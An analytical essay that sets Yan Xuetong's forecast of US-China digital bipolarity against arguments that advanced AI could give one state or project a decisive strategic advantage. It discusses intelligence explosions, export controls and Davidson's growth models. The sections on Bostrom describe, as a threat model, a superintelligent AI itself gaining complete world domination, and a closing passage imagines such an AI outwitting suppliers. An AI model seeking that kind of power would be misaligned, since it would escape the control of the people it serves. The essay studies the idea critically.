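# Yan Xuetong's digital bipolarity thesis and the argument that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage

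## Two separate forecasts of world power, up to 2019

Yan Xuetong, a scholar of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that digital technology will keep the United States and China as the world's only two superpowers for at least two decades from 2020. His thesis is called digital bipolarity. Some writers on AI safety and strategy make a seemingly opposite argument, that advanced artificial intelligence could put one actor in a position to dominate everyone else. They call this position a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014. Both ideas took shape before 2020, and they rest on different notions of what it means to be the strongest.

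### Polarity and how scholars judge it

Polarity is the number of states far stronger than all the rest. The world is unipolar with one such state, bipolar with two, and multipolar with several. The Cold War is the standard example of a bipolar world, and the 1990s, after the Soviet collapse, are the standard example of a unipolar one.

Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the modern study of power politics, called the United States and the Soviet Union superpowers because they had the greatest capabilities in the world and were far ahead of the next in rank. The political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) still uses this test, which does not require the two to be equal. She puts the Soviet economy, at its peak, at about 44 percent of the size of the American one, which was enough to sustain decades of rivalry.

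Scholars agree more on this counting rule than on what to count. Some treat power as the ability to get the outcomes a state wants, others as a stock of capabilities, and people often argue about the rise and fall of great powers without naming a threshold. Lind starts with the great powers of 1820 to 1990 on which historians agree, checks which common measures identify them, and uses those measures to set the level a newcomer has to reach. Many of these great powers had only a quarter or a third of the leader's output. By this standard, she finds that China is already a superpower, ahead of the Soviet Union at its height on most measures, and that the world is bipolar again. Japan and Germany have the economies of great powers but not the armed forces, and India and Russia spend far too little on their militaries to qualify. Her thresholds are less useful for this report because they come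 from 1820 to 1990 and so cannot be used to tell whether a new technology has changed what a state needs in order to compete.

People care how many great powers there are because they expect different dangers from each arrangement. Kenneth Waltz thought systems with two great powers were more stable than those with three or more, while Barry Posen called bipolarity "a system of chronic overreaction". Scholars also disagree about unipolarity. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that a single dominant power discourages rivals and so keeps the peace. Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended.

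### Yan Xuetong's forecasts

Yan was born in 1952, received his doctorate from Berkeley in 1992 and worked at a research institute affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security before joining Tsinghua, according to the biographical note in *The World in 2024 as Viewed by Yan Xuetong (Part 2)* (2023). He publishes many predictions with specific dates. The two central ones in his *Inertia of History* (2019), first published in Chinese in 2013, were that by 2023 China would be a superpower and the world would be bipolar.

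This was an unpopular view in China. When Yan made a similar case in a newspaper at the end of 2011, 7.8 percent of the 13,283 people who answered an online poll about it agreed that China would become a superpower. In the preface to the book, he made fun of colleagues who protect themselves with phrases like "in the foreseeable future", and he limited his own forecast to ten years because he did not think his discipline could forecast twenty years ahead with any accuracy. In 2018 he again told the newspaper Cankao Xiaoxi that he would forecast no more than ten years ahead, and that anything beyond that was unscientific. His later thesis on digital technology covers two decades, which exceeds his own limit.

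Yan (2015) explained his forecast to a general audience in *A Bipolar World is More Likely Than a Unipolar or Multipolar One*. He judges polarity by the comparative strength of the major powers and the strategic relationships among them. On strength, he expected only China to narrow the gap with the United States over the following decade. China's economy had passed 60 percent of the size of the American economy, while India's overall strength was less than an eighth of America's. Even if China only kept pace with the United States, both would move further ahead of all other countries, which would be enough for bipolarity.

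He also offered a formula for a country's overall strength:

*comprehensive strength = political might × (military might + economic might + cultural might)*

Political might, roughly the quality of a government's leadership and its capacity for reform, multiplies everything else. If the sum in brackets grows by 5 percent in a year and political might by 10 percent, total strength grows by 15.5 percent. Yan used this to explain how China's strength could be rising faster after 2012 even as its economic growth slowed, and he credited the anti-corruption campaign and a more active foreign policy. But he gave no scale for political might, so readers cannot check whether total strength rose, and the most important term is also the easiest to adjust after the fact.

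The evidence on relationships was more concrete and less favorable to China. The United States had about 60 allies, while China had no comparable alliances, only 58 "cooperative partnerships", including one with the United States. Yan nonetheless saw the major powers dividing into two camps, with China and Russia on one side of the disputes over Syria and Ukraine and the Western powers on the other.

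By the start of 2019, in *The Age of Uneasy Peace*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Yan treated the return of bipolarity as settled and asked what it would be like. China would be the "junior superpower". He projected that by 2023 the American defence budget might reach $800 billion and the Chinese one exceed $300 billion, with no other power above $80 billion. He wrote that the material gap between the two had barely narrowed in recent years, and that the change was instead in American willingness to lead.

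Yan's uneasy peace is a rivalry that nuclear weapons keep from becoming direct war. Neither side can build a missile shield good enough to make it safe from a counterattack, so each keeps a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. The competition therefore moves into markets and technology. Most other countries would hedge, siding with Washington on some issues and with Beijing on others, as American allies in Asia already did when they relied on the United States for security and on China for trade. However, Yan said that wars between the superpowers' clients "cannot be ruled out".

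Yan calls China the junior partner, but near the end of the article he describes it and the United States as "evenly matched in their power" and therefore unable to settle the struggle for supremacy. Only the nuclear half of his argument supports so strong a conclusion, because a junior superpower with a secure second strike is safe from conquest even if it is weaker in every other way.

### What the 82.3 percent is worth

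In January 2024 a seminar at Tsinghua reviewed the 2013 book, and Yan reported the results in an essay published in English as The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong*. He counted 298 predictions, two of which could not be checked for lack of data, and marked 243.5 of the other 296 as correct, or 82.3 percent. The half point was for a prediction that China and the United States would have the most internet users, since India overtook the United States in 2022. Yan had decided in advance that 65 percent would show that the method was scientific, 75 percent that it was worth consulting, and 85 percent that people could act on it.

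Few scholars submit to this kind of audit, and Yan deserves credit for it. But a hit rate means little without a measure of how difficult the predictions were. The book's method, as its title suggests, was to assume that most trends would continue. A forecaster who wrote "no change of direction" 298 times would also have scored well, and Yan did not calculate how well. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgment, in which specialists had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past rates when they forecast changes of leader, policy shifts and economic indicators. Yan partly concedes the point when he writes that predictions which match mainstream opinion contribute little even if they come true.

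The tally also gives every prediction the same weight, and some of the misses were large. Yan had expected China's economy to grow by more than 7 percent a year on average and, with a stronger currency, to overtake America's by 2023, but neither happened. He blames national pride for his optimism about Chinese growth and admits he failed to foresee several of China's neighbours moving closer to the United States. By his own account, the book was more accurate about the comparative strength of the major powers than about particular events, which often depended on leaders whose influence he had underestimated. The misses cluster in 2022 and 2023, at the end of the forecast period, which is consistent with Tetlock's finding that forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked.

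Scholars still disagree about whether the world is bipolar, so whether Yan's central prediction was correct depends on who judges it. Lind's finding is better evidence for the prediction than the 82.3 percent figure, because she reached the same answer by a method Yan played no part in developing or applying. In his review, Yan cautioned that the gap in power between China and the United States might widen over the coming decade. In his next ten-year forecast, given in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, Yan (2026) again expects the gap to shrink.

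### Bostrom's question

Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to know whether the long-run future would have one ruler or many, rather than how states would rank. In an early note, *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to block any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses people in nearly every domain) would qualify. One route was a technological breakthrough that gave one agency a decisive lead, which it then used to stop others from catching up.

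Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He gave no date by which the claim could be proved wrong, so it hardly counts as a forecast by the standards of Yan's preface.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called the decisive lead a "decisive strategic advantage". Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis quotes its definition as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination". The holder would be a project to build superintelligent AI, or the AI itself. Bostrom used the term to ask whether the first project to succeed would be far enough ahead to dictate what happens next, or whether several projects would succeed close together and have to coexist. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* gives the first premise of his overall argument as the claim that someone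 will probably build superintelligence within decades or centuries, and the second as the claim that some superintelligent agent would then probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. It became common only later to describe a state, usually the United States, as the potential holder. A separate literature covers how AI might deliver such an advantage.

The standard for a decisive strategic advantage is very high. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party may also have to be safe from every present and future attack. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale gives a more testable definition, in which the holder can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing its own development. He adds that the holder must plausibly be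 willing to do so. Bostrom had separated having the advantage from being willing to use it, and his version is easier to compare with polarity, which also depends on what states have.

### Why one superpower is not one ruler

Yan's forecast of two powers and Bostrom's of one differ in more than the number of powers, because a world with one superpower is still far from a world under one ruler. Monteiro writes that a unipolar system still consists of many independent states, and that the strongest cannot control what the others do. He would call a state with that control a hegemon, and his theory of unipolarity would no longer apply. A state that gained a decisive strategic advantage and used it would be a hegemon in this sense.

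The United States after the Cold War shows how wide the gap is. By Monteiro's figures, around 2010 it accounted for close to half of the world's military spending and had armed forces ten times as powerful as any other country's. Yet he lists eight states that could deter it, by which he means that they had a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. All eight have nuclear weapons. The list includes Russia, despite the sharp decline of its economy and conventional forces since Soviet times, and North Korea. Monteiro later argued, according to a review by Stuenkel (2014), that nuclear weapons guarantee the survival of any major power that has them.

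Monteiro also says the United States had "a chance" in those years of disarming Russia with a nuclear first strike. If so, Russia's deterrent was weaker than the general rule suggests. But a president who ordered such a strike would have risked American cities, and even destroying every Russian missile would have left the country unconquered. Pimpale concludes more generally that an advantage is decisive only if it defeats retaliation, whether by removing the victim's ability to strike back, its will to do so, or the harm it can do.

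A state can also come close to a decisive strategic advantage in a world with more than one great power, as the United States arguably did from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. People who write about decisive strategic advantage often cite those years as the nearest precedent. In the online discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it built more weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The second reader seems to have the better case for the first year or so, when the bombs were few and had to get past Soviet air defences. Monteiro does not count these years as unipolar, because Soviet armies outmatched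 all others on the Eurasian landmass.

Mateusz makes a related point about the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where being "merely much more powerful" did not bring political control. These cases are weaker evidence than he suggests, since the United States fought all three with a fraction of its strength. They do show that a lead in resources may give a government far less power than it appears to if the government is willing to commit only part of those resources.

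The outcome could fit neither forecast. Suppose AI made the United States so much richer and better armed that China was no longer a comparable power, but China kept enough surviving warheads to destroy American cities. The world would be unipolar and Yan would be wrong, yet no state would hold a decisive strategic advantage. Even a state that alone had the most advanced AI could go years without gaining one. Evidence that one country is pulling ahead in AI therefore counts against Yan's thesis long before it supports a forecast of world domination, which would also require a way to overcome the other side's nuclear weapons.

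## Yan's argument for digital bipolarity and its critics, 2020 to 2024

In June 2020, Yan argued in *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age* (Yan 2020) that digital technology had given states new ways to protect themselves, grow rich and win support abroad. He held that competition in cyberspace now mattered more to the leading powers than competition over territory. He expected further advances to change international politics in many ways, but predicted that the United States and China would remain the two poles for at least two decades, twice the length of his usual forecast. He set out the steps of this argument in talks and essays over the next four years. The argument explains fairly well why most countries might fall behind the United States and China, but much less well why those two should stay level with each other.

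### From data to wealth

The argument starts from a difference between data and natural resources such as oil: using a digital service produces more data, whereas burning oil leaves less of it. In a June 2023 talk, published as *Yan Xuetong says digital space is even more important than people realize*, Yan compared raw data to timber, which becomes wealth only after someone makes it into a table and sells it. His example was Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, which he said sells drivers the names and pickup points of passengers. Each ride earns the driver money and creates more data. In *Counter-Globalization and China's Foreign Policy Option*, Yan (2024) described a cycle of collecting data, analysing them and selling products based on them, with consumption of those products generating more data. A country with better technology runs the cycle faster and so gets rich faster.

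Yan treats data both as the main source of new wealth and as something a state has to guard closely, but guarding data closely can hold back the companies that make money from them. *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics* (Wang, 2025) recounts how China's data-security rules forced one such company, Didi, to delist from the New York Stock Exchange in 2021.

The cycle also gives no reason why there should be only two leaders. In a September 2020 talk, summarised in the Institute of Chinese Studies' *Implications of China-US Competition in the Digital Age* (2020), Yan put the digital economy above half of GDP in the United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea and France. Yan (2021), in *Avoiding War, but Always Worried*, put it at nearly 40 percent in China. By his figures, the digital economy's share of GDP was larger in four middling powers than in China, and if a larger share meant faster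 growth, those four should have been catching up with China. China does have far more people producing data and a much bigger home market than they do. That is a reasonable argument for two superpowers, but it depends as much on population and output as on digital technology.

### How big is the digital economy?

Yan's percentages depend on a very broad definition of the digital economy, as he acknowledged in 2021 with the words "broadly defined". The best-known figures of this kind come from a Chinese state institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Its *Digital Economy Development in China (2020)* counts digital industries, such as telecommunications and software, and the digital part of other industries. Shen Yi's Chinese-language article *Building a New International Political and Economic Order for the Digital Age* (2023) quotes the academy's estimate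 that the digital economy made up 45 percent of GDP across 47 countries in 2021, with 55.7 percent in the developed ones and 29.8 percent in the developing ones.

China's five-year plan of March 2021 used a narrower measure, the output of core digital industries alone, which was 7.9 percent of GDP in 2020. China's digital economy was therefore about five times as large on the broad measure.

His growth figures vary too. According to the Institute of Chinese Studies, he said in 2020 that the digital economy had grown about 2.5 times as fast as world GDP over fifteen years. In 2023 Yan said it had grown 1.5 times as fast since 2015. Both figures could be right, since the periods differ. The multiple for a single country can fall between them. *Data and contemporary economics* reports that China's digital economy grew by 15.6 percent in 2019, about twice its nominal GDP growth of 7.85 percent.

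However, the faster growth that Yan relies on has to fade as the digital economy's share of the total rises, and the higher multiple cannot last once that share reaches half. If the digital half grew 2.5 times as fast as the whole economy, it would contribute 125% of total growth, so the other half would have to be shrinking. At 1.5 times, the other half would still grow, at half the overall rate.

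Some of that growth also comes from relabelling existing output. When a car factory adopts new software, part of its output can start to count as digital even if it makes no more cars. Yan can safely say that the digital share is rising, but his multiples do not measure how much richer digital technology makes one country than another.

### Cybersecurity and the fear of subversion

If wealth comes from cyberspace, states have to protect it there. In the 2023 talk, Yan said cybersecurity was at least as important as territorial security, and he personally considered it more important, because an attacker can damage physical facilities without sending troops. His usual example is the American cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme. The Institute of Chinese Studies quotes him as saying that a virus "totally destroyed" a nuclear laboratory. This greatly overstates the damage, since the Stuxnet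 worm damaged centrifuges and Iran went on enriching uranium.

Yan also thinks the internet has changed how governments fall. He argues that a rumour on social media can turn a population against its rulers at almost no cost, so a superpower that wants to change another country's government no longer needs a proxy war. He compared fighting one to sending telegrams when you have WeChat.

In the last days of 2021, Yan wrote that cybersecurity "rather than territorial security" was now the core of national security. Russia invaded Ukraine two months later. Yan has since attributed Russia's difficulties to digital capabilities that lag behind NATO's. This gap may explain part of the war's course, but the war was still about territory, and by his own estimate it had killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people by June 2023.

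Yan's narrower claim about the United States and China holds up better, since neither would become much richer or safer online by seizing the other's land. Taiwan is an exception because it is the subject of a territorial dispute and makes most of the world's advanced chips, which Yan calls the centre of the competition.

Wang instead attributes the technology rivalry mainly to fear. A hostile government can use data to spread propaganda, recruit officials or find weak points in a network. So when one government tightens its hold on data for its own protection, others suspect it of preparing to use the data against them. This is a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures frighten the other.

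In Wang's account, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance confirmed Beijing's fears. In February 2014 China put internet policy under a central leading group, and it later required operators of critical infrastructure to store important data inside the country. The theft of millions of federal employees' records in 2014 and 2015 and Russian interference in the 2016 election alarmed Washington. Washington came to see China's controls as a threat and began pushing Chinese companies out of its technology networks. China took this as hostility and decided to build alternatives.

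If Wang is right, the two countries might calm their rivalry by reassuring each other about data, even if the world stayed bipolar. But some of Wang's evidence suggests that the distribution of power matters. Russia interfered in the 2016 US election, yet Wang's main examples of American decoupling concern China. Wang cites John Bolton, then national security adviser, who recalled officials believing that China could bring "considerably greater resources" to election meddling than Russia could. American officials seem to have feared China more because it was stronger.

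### Talent, standards and hedging

Yan expects the contest to be decided by innovation, which he thinks depends on people. He argued in 2020 that if two countries spend the same on research, the one with more good engineers and scientists will lead, which makes education and recruitment strategic questions. He read American decoupling partly as an attempt to stop Chinese scientists from learning in the United States and taking their skills home.

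An innovator also needs customers, and Yan expected the United States and China to compete hardest for those in East Asia, whose digital economy he ranked above Europe's. In 2023 he added that new technology has to be cheap enough to win foreign markets. A state gains most from setting the technical standard. Once many countries build their networks to one standard, their equipment no longer works with the alternatives, and switching becomes expensive. Yan calls this path dependence, and it is the part of his argument that best explains how an early lead could last. It also explains the American policy he describes as "small yard, high wall", under which the United States shares advanced technology with a small group of capable countries and keeps China out.

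The abstract of Yan's 2020 talk, published by the Institute of Chinese Studies, uses the phrase "China-US digital bipolarity" and repeats his 2019 prediction that most countries will hedge rather than join either camp. Each superpower would judge these countries largely by whose digital technology they accept.

Path dependence is a reason to doubt this prediction. A government can buy Chinese goods while hosting American troops, but it is harder to run one telephone network on two incompatible standards. If digital technology matters as much as Yan says, hedging should become harder over time.

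Later writers disagree about how much room the US-China rivalry leaves other countries. Sebastian Contin Trillo-Figueroa, writing for China-US Focus in December 2025, calls the result "orbital bipolarity" and thinks other powers keep only "the fiction of choice and autonomy". *Revisiting World-Systems Theory in the Age of Dual-Core Competition* (2026) argues that the rivalry gives weaker countries space to bargain, although standards, trade and finance remain chokepoints. The European Union's position falls between these two accounts. *Dimensions of rivalry* describes it as refusing to choose between an American and a Chinese technological sphere but unable to keep an equal distance from both. This still counts as hedging, though the EU has much less freedom than the term suggests.

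Asked in 2020 whether the internet would split in two, Yan instead predicted many overlapping groups, such as a digital supply chain linking Germany, Japan, India and Australia. These groups would weaken his thesis if they became independent of both superpowers, because the superpowers' lead over other countries depends partly on those countries needing their technology.

### Peace without trust

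Yan still attributes the uneasy peace described in his 2019 article to nuclear deterrence, which also kept the peace in the Cold War, but he adds a digital explanation. He argues that data grow with use, so the superpowers have less reason to fight over them than they had to fight over oil or land. Cyberattacks may do great economic damage, but they kill few people. Yan therefore expects the superpowers to express their hostility through hacking, broken agreements and technological decoupling. In *Will the World Move Into a New Cold War After the Pandemic?*, Yan (2020) called this "an order of bad faith" and blamed it mainly on the lack of a global leader.

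Yan insists that digital bipolarity is not a new cold war, which he defines as spreading an ideology through proxy wars. Winning a proxy war would not give either country better chips. In the Chinese-language article *The China-US "New Cold War" from a "Cold War" Perspective*, Huang Zhong (2022) also thinks a new cold war is unlikely but objects to this kind of definition. Proxy wars were fairly infrequent between 1945 and 1991, and the superpowers came close to fighting each other directly, most dangerously over Cuba in 1962. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace between them, but it came closer to failing than Yan's comparison implies.

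Data can also cause disputes between states. *The Rise of Data Politics* argues that governments have trouble agreeing on what data are worth and trusting one another not to misuse them. Such disputes are unlikely to start a war by themselves, but they make it less plausible that states will have little to fight about because data never run out.

In 2020 Yan predicted that the bipolar configuration would last at least two decades, until 2040 or later. In 2023 he predicted that the uneasy peace would last at least ten years and possibly twenty. The peace could break down while the world stayed bipolar, so a war over Taiwan would not by itself refute the 2020 forecast.

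### Is the world bipolar at all?

Critics have also disputed Yan's premise of bipolarity. Huang accepts that the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in output and total military spending. In 2020 the United States spent $778 billion on its armed forces, China $252 billion and Russia $62 billion. But Huang also considers military spending as a share of GDP and the size of nuclear arsenals, and China fails both tests. It spent only 1.7 percent of GDP on its military, against 3.7 percent in the United States, and had 350 nuclear warheads, against 5,550 American and 6,255 Russian ones. Around 1950, by contrast, the Soviet Union spent 13.8 percent of its output on its forces and outspent the United States in absolute terms. Huang concludes that a bipolar structure is far from formed, and that even by a lower nuclear standard China would be one of five poles.

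Huang leaves digital technology out of the test because the Soviet Union trailed the United States in technology and the world still became bipolar. This is a good point against Yan, because if a superpower could lag in technology for decades and remain a superpower, digital technology may matter less to polarity than he thinks. It also helps him, because China could then fall behind in technology without ending bipolarity.

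Huang's own two tests are weaker. Military spending as a share of GDP measures a country's effort, and China, which has the world's second-largest military budget at 1.7 percent of GDP, could spend much more. The warhead count conflicts with Huang's account of the Cold War, which dates the bipolar structure from the end of the Second World War, when the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons. Huang also admits that this structure was badly unbalanced, with a Soviet economy a third the size of the American one in 1950.

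*Innovation of Moral Realism and Dialogue with It* (Yan and Fang, 2024) includes a comment that also relies on warheads. According to the comment, American hegemony is declining, but the military balance is likely to favour the United States for at least several decades. The evidence given is a ratio of about 6,000 American warheads to 300 Chinese ones. But Russia has at least as many warheads as the United States, and hardly anyone considers it the other superpower. It would be better to compare what the United States and China can do with conventional forces far from home, since the United States has dozens of allies and China has almost none. Yan can reply that bipolarity does not require equality. In 2024 he wrote that power was unevenly divided, with the United States still ahead.

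Those who argue that the world is bipolar look mainly at the gap between the second- and third-ranked countries. Eurasia Group's *Bipolarity is Back* puts China's GDP in 2020 at 71 percent of America's, and its research spending in 2019 at 84 percent, up from 47 percent in 2010. Japan, in third place, had about a third of China's figure on both measures. The National Interest's *America Is Navigating a Bipolar Era Amid a Growing Chinese Threat* summarises the scholar Øystein Tunsjø's similar argument that the United States and China are "in a league by themselves".

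The dispute is partly about criteria, and each side can choose the ones that suit it. Lind's thresholds, which China meets, are harder to dismiss because she derived them from past great powers. On that evidence, Yan was probably right that the world was bipolar when he made his forecast, but none of these comparisons shows that it will stay bipolar until 2040.

### Why neither should outrun the other

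Yan's cycle favours whoever is ahead. In 2023 he used this logic to explain American technology controls, arguing that a country that cannot catch up technologically accumulates wealth more slowly, so the gap does not narrow. The same reasoning suggests that a modest American lead over China should grow. Yan came close to accepting this in 2024, when he predicted that the two countries would increase their economic lead over other powers, "and possibly with each other depending on strategies". He also warned that if China could not make the cycle work, it could not compete.

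Yan does mention some constraints on the United States. It still needs Chinese consumers, so it has cut ties with China mainly in technology, whereas it tried to contain the Soviet Union in every area. When shut out, China builds its own supply chains. Trade and China's domestic industry may delay a decisive American lead but cannot rule one out, and China's nuclear weapons protect its survival but do not stop it from losing rank.

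Yan's figures provide a better defence than any of these. His 2024 essay gives the United States 24 percent of world GDP and China 17.7 percent, which puts China's economy at about 74 percent of the American level. Lind estimates that the Soviet economy peaked at about 44 percent. For China to fall to that level in twenty years, the American economy would have to grow about 2.6 percentage points a year faster than China's. Yan puts every other major power at less than a quarter of China's size, and a country starting at a quarter would have to grow about seven points a year faster than China to catch up in the same time.

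Yan's shares are almost identical to those Huang quotes for 2021, so they may have been out of date by 2024 and the real margin smaller. Even so, bipolarity could survive considerable American success. This defence rests on the starting sizes of the economies, so it would work equally well for a thesis that had nothing to do with data. Digital technology mostly threatens this defence, because a cycle that rewards the leader is one of the few things that could sustain a growth gap of 2.6 percentage points for two decades.

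In the same essay, Yan cites ChatGPT and writes that people working with AI can now "produce like factories". He takes this as another reason for China to compete in technology rather than ideology. But if AI raises output that much, the country that gets the best AI first could grow faster than any rival in recorded history, and the margin Yan describes would depend on how soon the other country caught up.

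## The case that AI could let one state dominate, and the objections, to 2025

Writers on AI strategy argue that a country which falls behind might never catch up, because AI can do AI research. Better AI speeds up the research, which produces better AI, and they call rapid progress of this kind an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if all these copies together made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival six months behind would then lag by five years of progress at the old pace.

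The loop could also slow to a stop, because ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Economists express this with a number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, and if it is below 1, progress slows. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude from past progress in algorithms that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Training a new model from scratch takes months, and testing ideas takes a lot of compute (the chips and computing capacity that train and run AI), but they think there are ways around both bottlenecks. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add that the result depends on how far software is from its limits,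 so even a fast explosion could end early.

To dominate, a state with a lead in AI would still have to turn it into power over other states. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries in most ways but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer has to fear them. Only the monopoly would amount to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the leap in capability would also have to be sudden. If it were gradual, other states would see it coming and could build their own systems or interfere before the lead became decisive.

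### Amodei's two worlds

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied this reasoning to the United States and China in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips, which American companies would have. He thought the world would be "bipolar" if China got them too and "unipolar", at least for a time, if it did not. Because AI helps to build smarter AI, he argued, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He therefore said the most important factor in which outcome occurred was well-enforced export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

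The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that came close to American ones at lower cost, and many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, worth about $1 billion, within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. He thought smugglers might be able to hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but doubted they could hide ten or a hundred billion.

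He also thought that parity in AI might not last. China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and with its large industrial base it might take "a commanding lead". If he is right, a bipolar world could give way to Chinese dominance. But he gave no estimate of how much more China would devote to military AI, and in 2020 the United States spent about three times as much as China on its armed forces.

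Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls. He also defines poles as the states (with their allies) that have the most powerful AI, while Yan defines them as the states with the most power overall. China could lack the best AI and remain a superpower for years, so Amodei's unipolar world could at first still be bipolar by Yan's definition.

In the online discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one comment objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately. A reply answered that China would probably not have enough compute to run them competitively. That supports Amodei's emphasis on chips, since a stolen model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

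### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, August 2025), Tom Davidson explores how a country could become dominant without war. He calls the essay speculative and leaves military action out of it.

His main argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Today a richer country cannot quickly produce more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output to invest in still more labour. Growth would become superexponential, meaning each doubling of output would take less time than the last. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

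Under exponential growth, output *Y* follows dY/dt = gY, and the ratio between the outputs of two countries with the same *g* stays constant. In Davidson's model, the growth rate is proportional to output, so dY/dt = kY² and the bigger economy grows faster in percentage terms. The solution is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), which becomes infinite at T = 1/(kY₀).

The size of the leader's advantage depends on the shape of the growth path. Suppose two states follow the same path, six months apart. If growth is exponential and output doubles every year, the leader's economy is always 1.41 times the size of the follower's. If output instead follows 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the leader's output would become infinite, the ratio is (T − t + 0.5)/(T − t).

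| Time left before T (illustration) | Leader's output divided by follower's | Time until the leader next doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 2 | 3 months |
| 0.05 years (18 days) | 11 | 9 days |

No real economy would reach T. Output cannot be infinite, because energy and raw materials are finite, machines take time to build other machines, and technology has physical limits. If the leader hits a ceiling and the follower stays on the same path, the follower reaches it six months later and the gap closes. A short lead therefore matters little unless the leader uses it to do something irreversible. The gap in output also becomes large only when the economy is doubling in days or weeks.

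Davidson's own example assumes a much longer lead. A country whose economy is 50 percent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at today's 3 percent growth. He calculates that if output came to double every two years, the leader would be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. But that holds only if the two-year doublings last the full 14 years. On the curve in his model, a leader 14 years ahead would be only 4.5 times as large when its next doubling takes two years.

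### Davidson's conditions

Trade between other countries makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries producing the other three quarters traded with one another and had the same technology, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks AI could push the United States past half, because Britain's share rose eightfold around the industrial revolution, and an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would bring the American share to about 70 percent. This is a weak precedent, because Britain's share rose from 1 percent to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900 and never came near half.

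A bloc of the United States and its allies would start closer, but Davidson's rounded shares for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia total only 50.5 percent, so the bloc could lose its majority if one large member left.

The leader must also accept a temporary loss of income. No country makes advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to reproduce the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. He thinks a leader might accept that loss, or separate from its partners gradually, because an economy that doubles every year soon recovers.

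Copying troubles Davidson more. DeepSeek reproduced American training methods within months, and American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. If engineers at a German factory used American AI to learn how to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that make Americans richer. Davidson expects such an effort only if a small group seized power in the United States, or if an American-led bloc extended the chip controls to shut authoritarian countries out of AGI.

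He also considers whether the members of a bloc would trust each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology could prevent this, and that a single country's government could forbid it.

In the online discussion of the essay, one reader argued that copying foreign technology happens at human speed. If AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, foreign engineers would spend months taking apart a product that was already obsolete. Davidson answered that those engineers would have AI too, perhaps bought from the leading country's companies. The reader doubted that the leading country would sell its best systems.

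They disagreed about trade as well. Davidson thought a company like ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. The reader thought a superintelligent AI could buy the company, outwit it or go to its suppliers, and compared the company to the peoples who supplied European colonisers with labour and raw materials and kept little of the gain. Davidson conceded that a country with a six-month lead could outgrow the world if its stock of machines grew fast enough, but he doubted that the stock would double in under three months. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on this doubling time. If the number of factories takes a year to double, as Davidson guesses it would soon after AGI, a rival six months behind has time to catch up.

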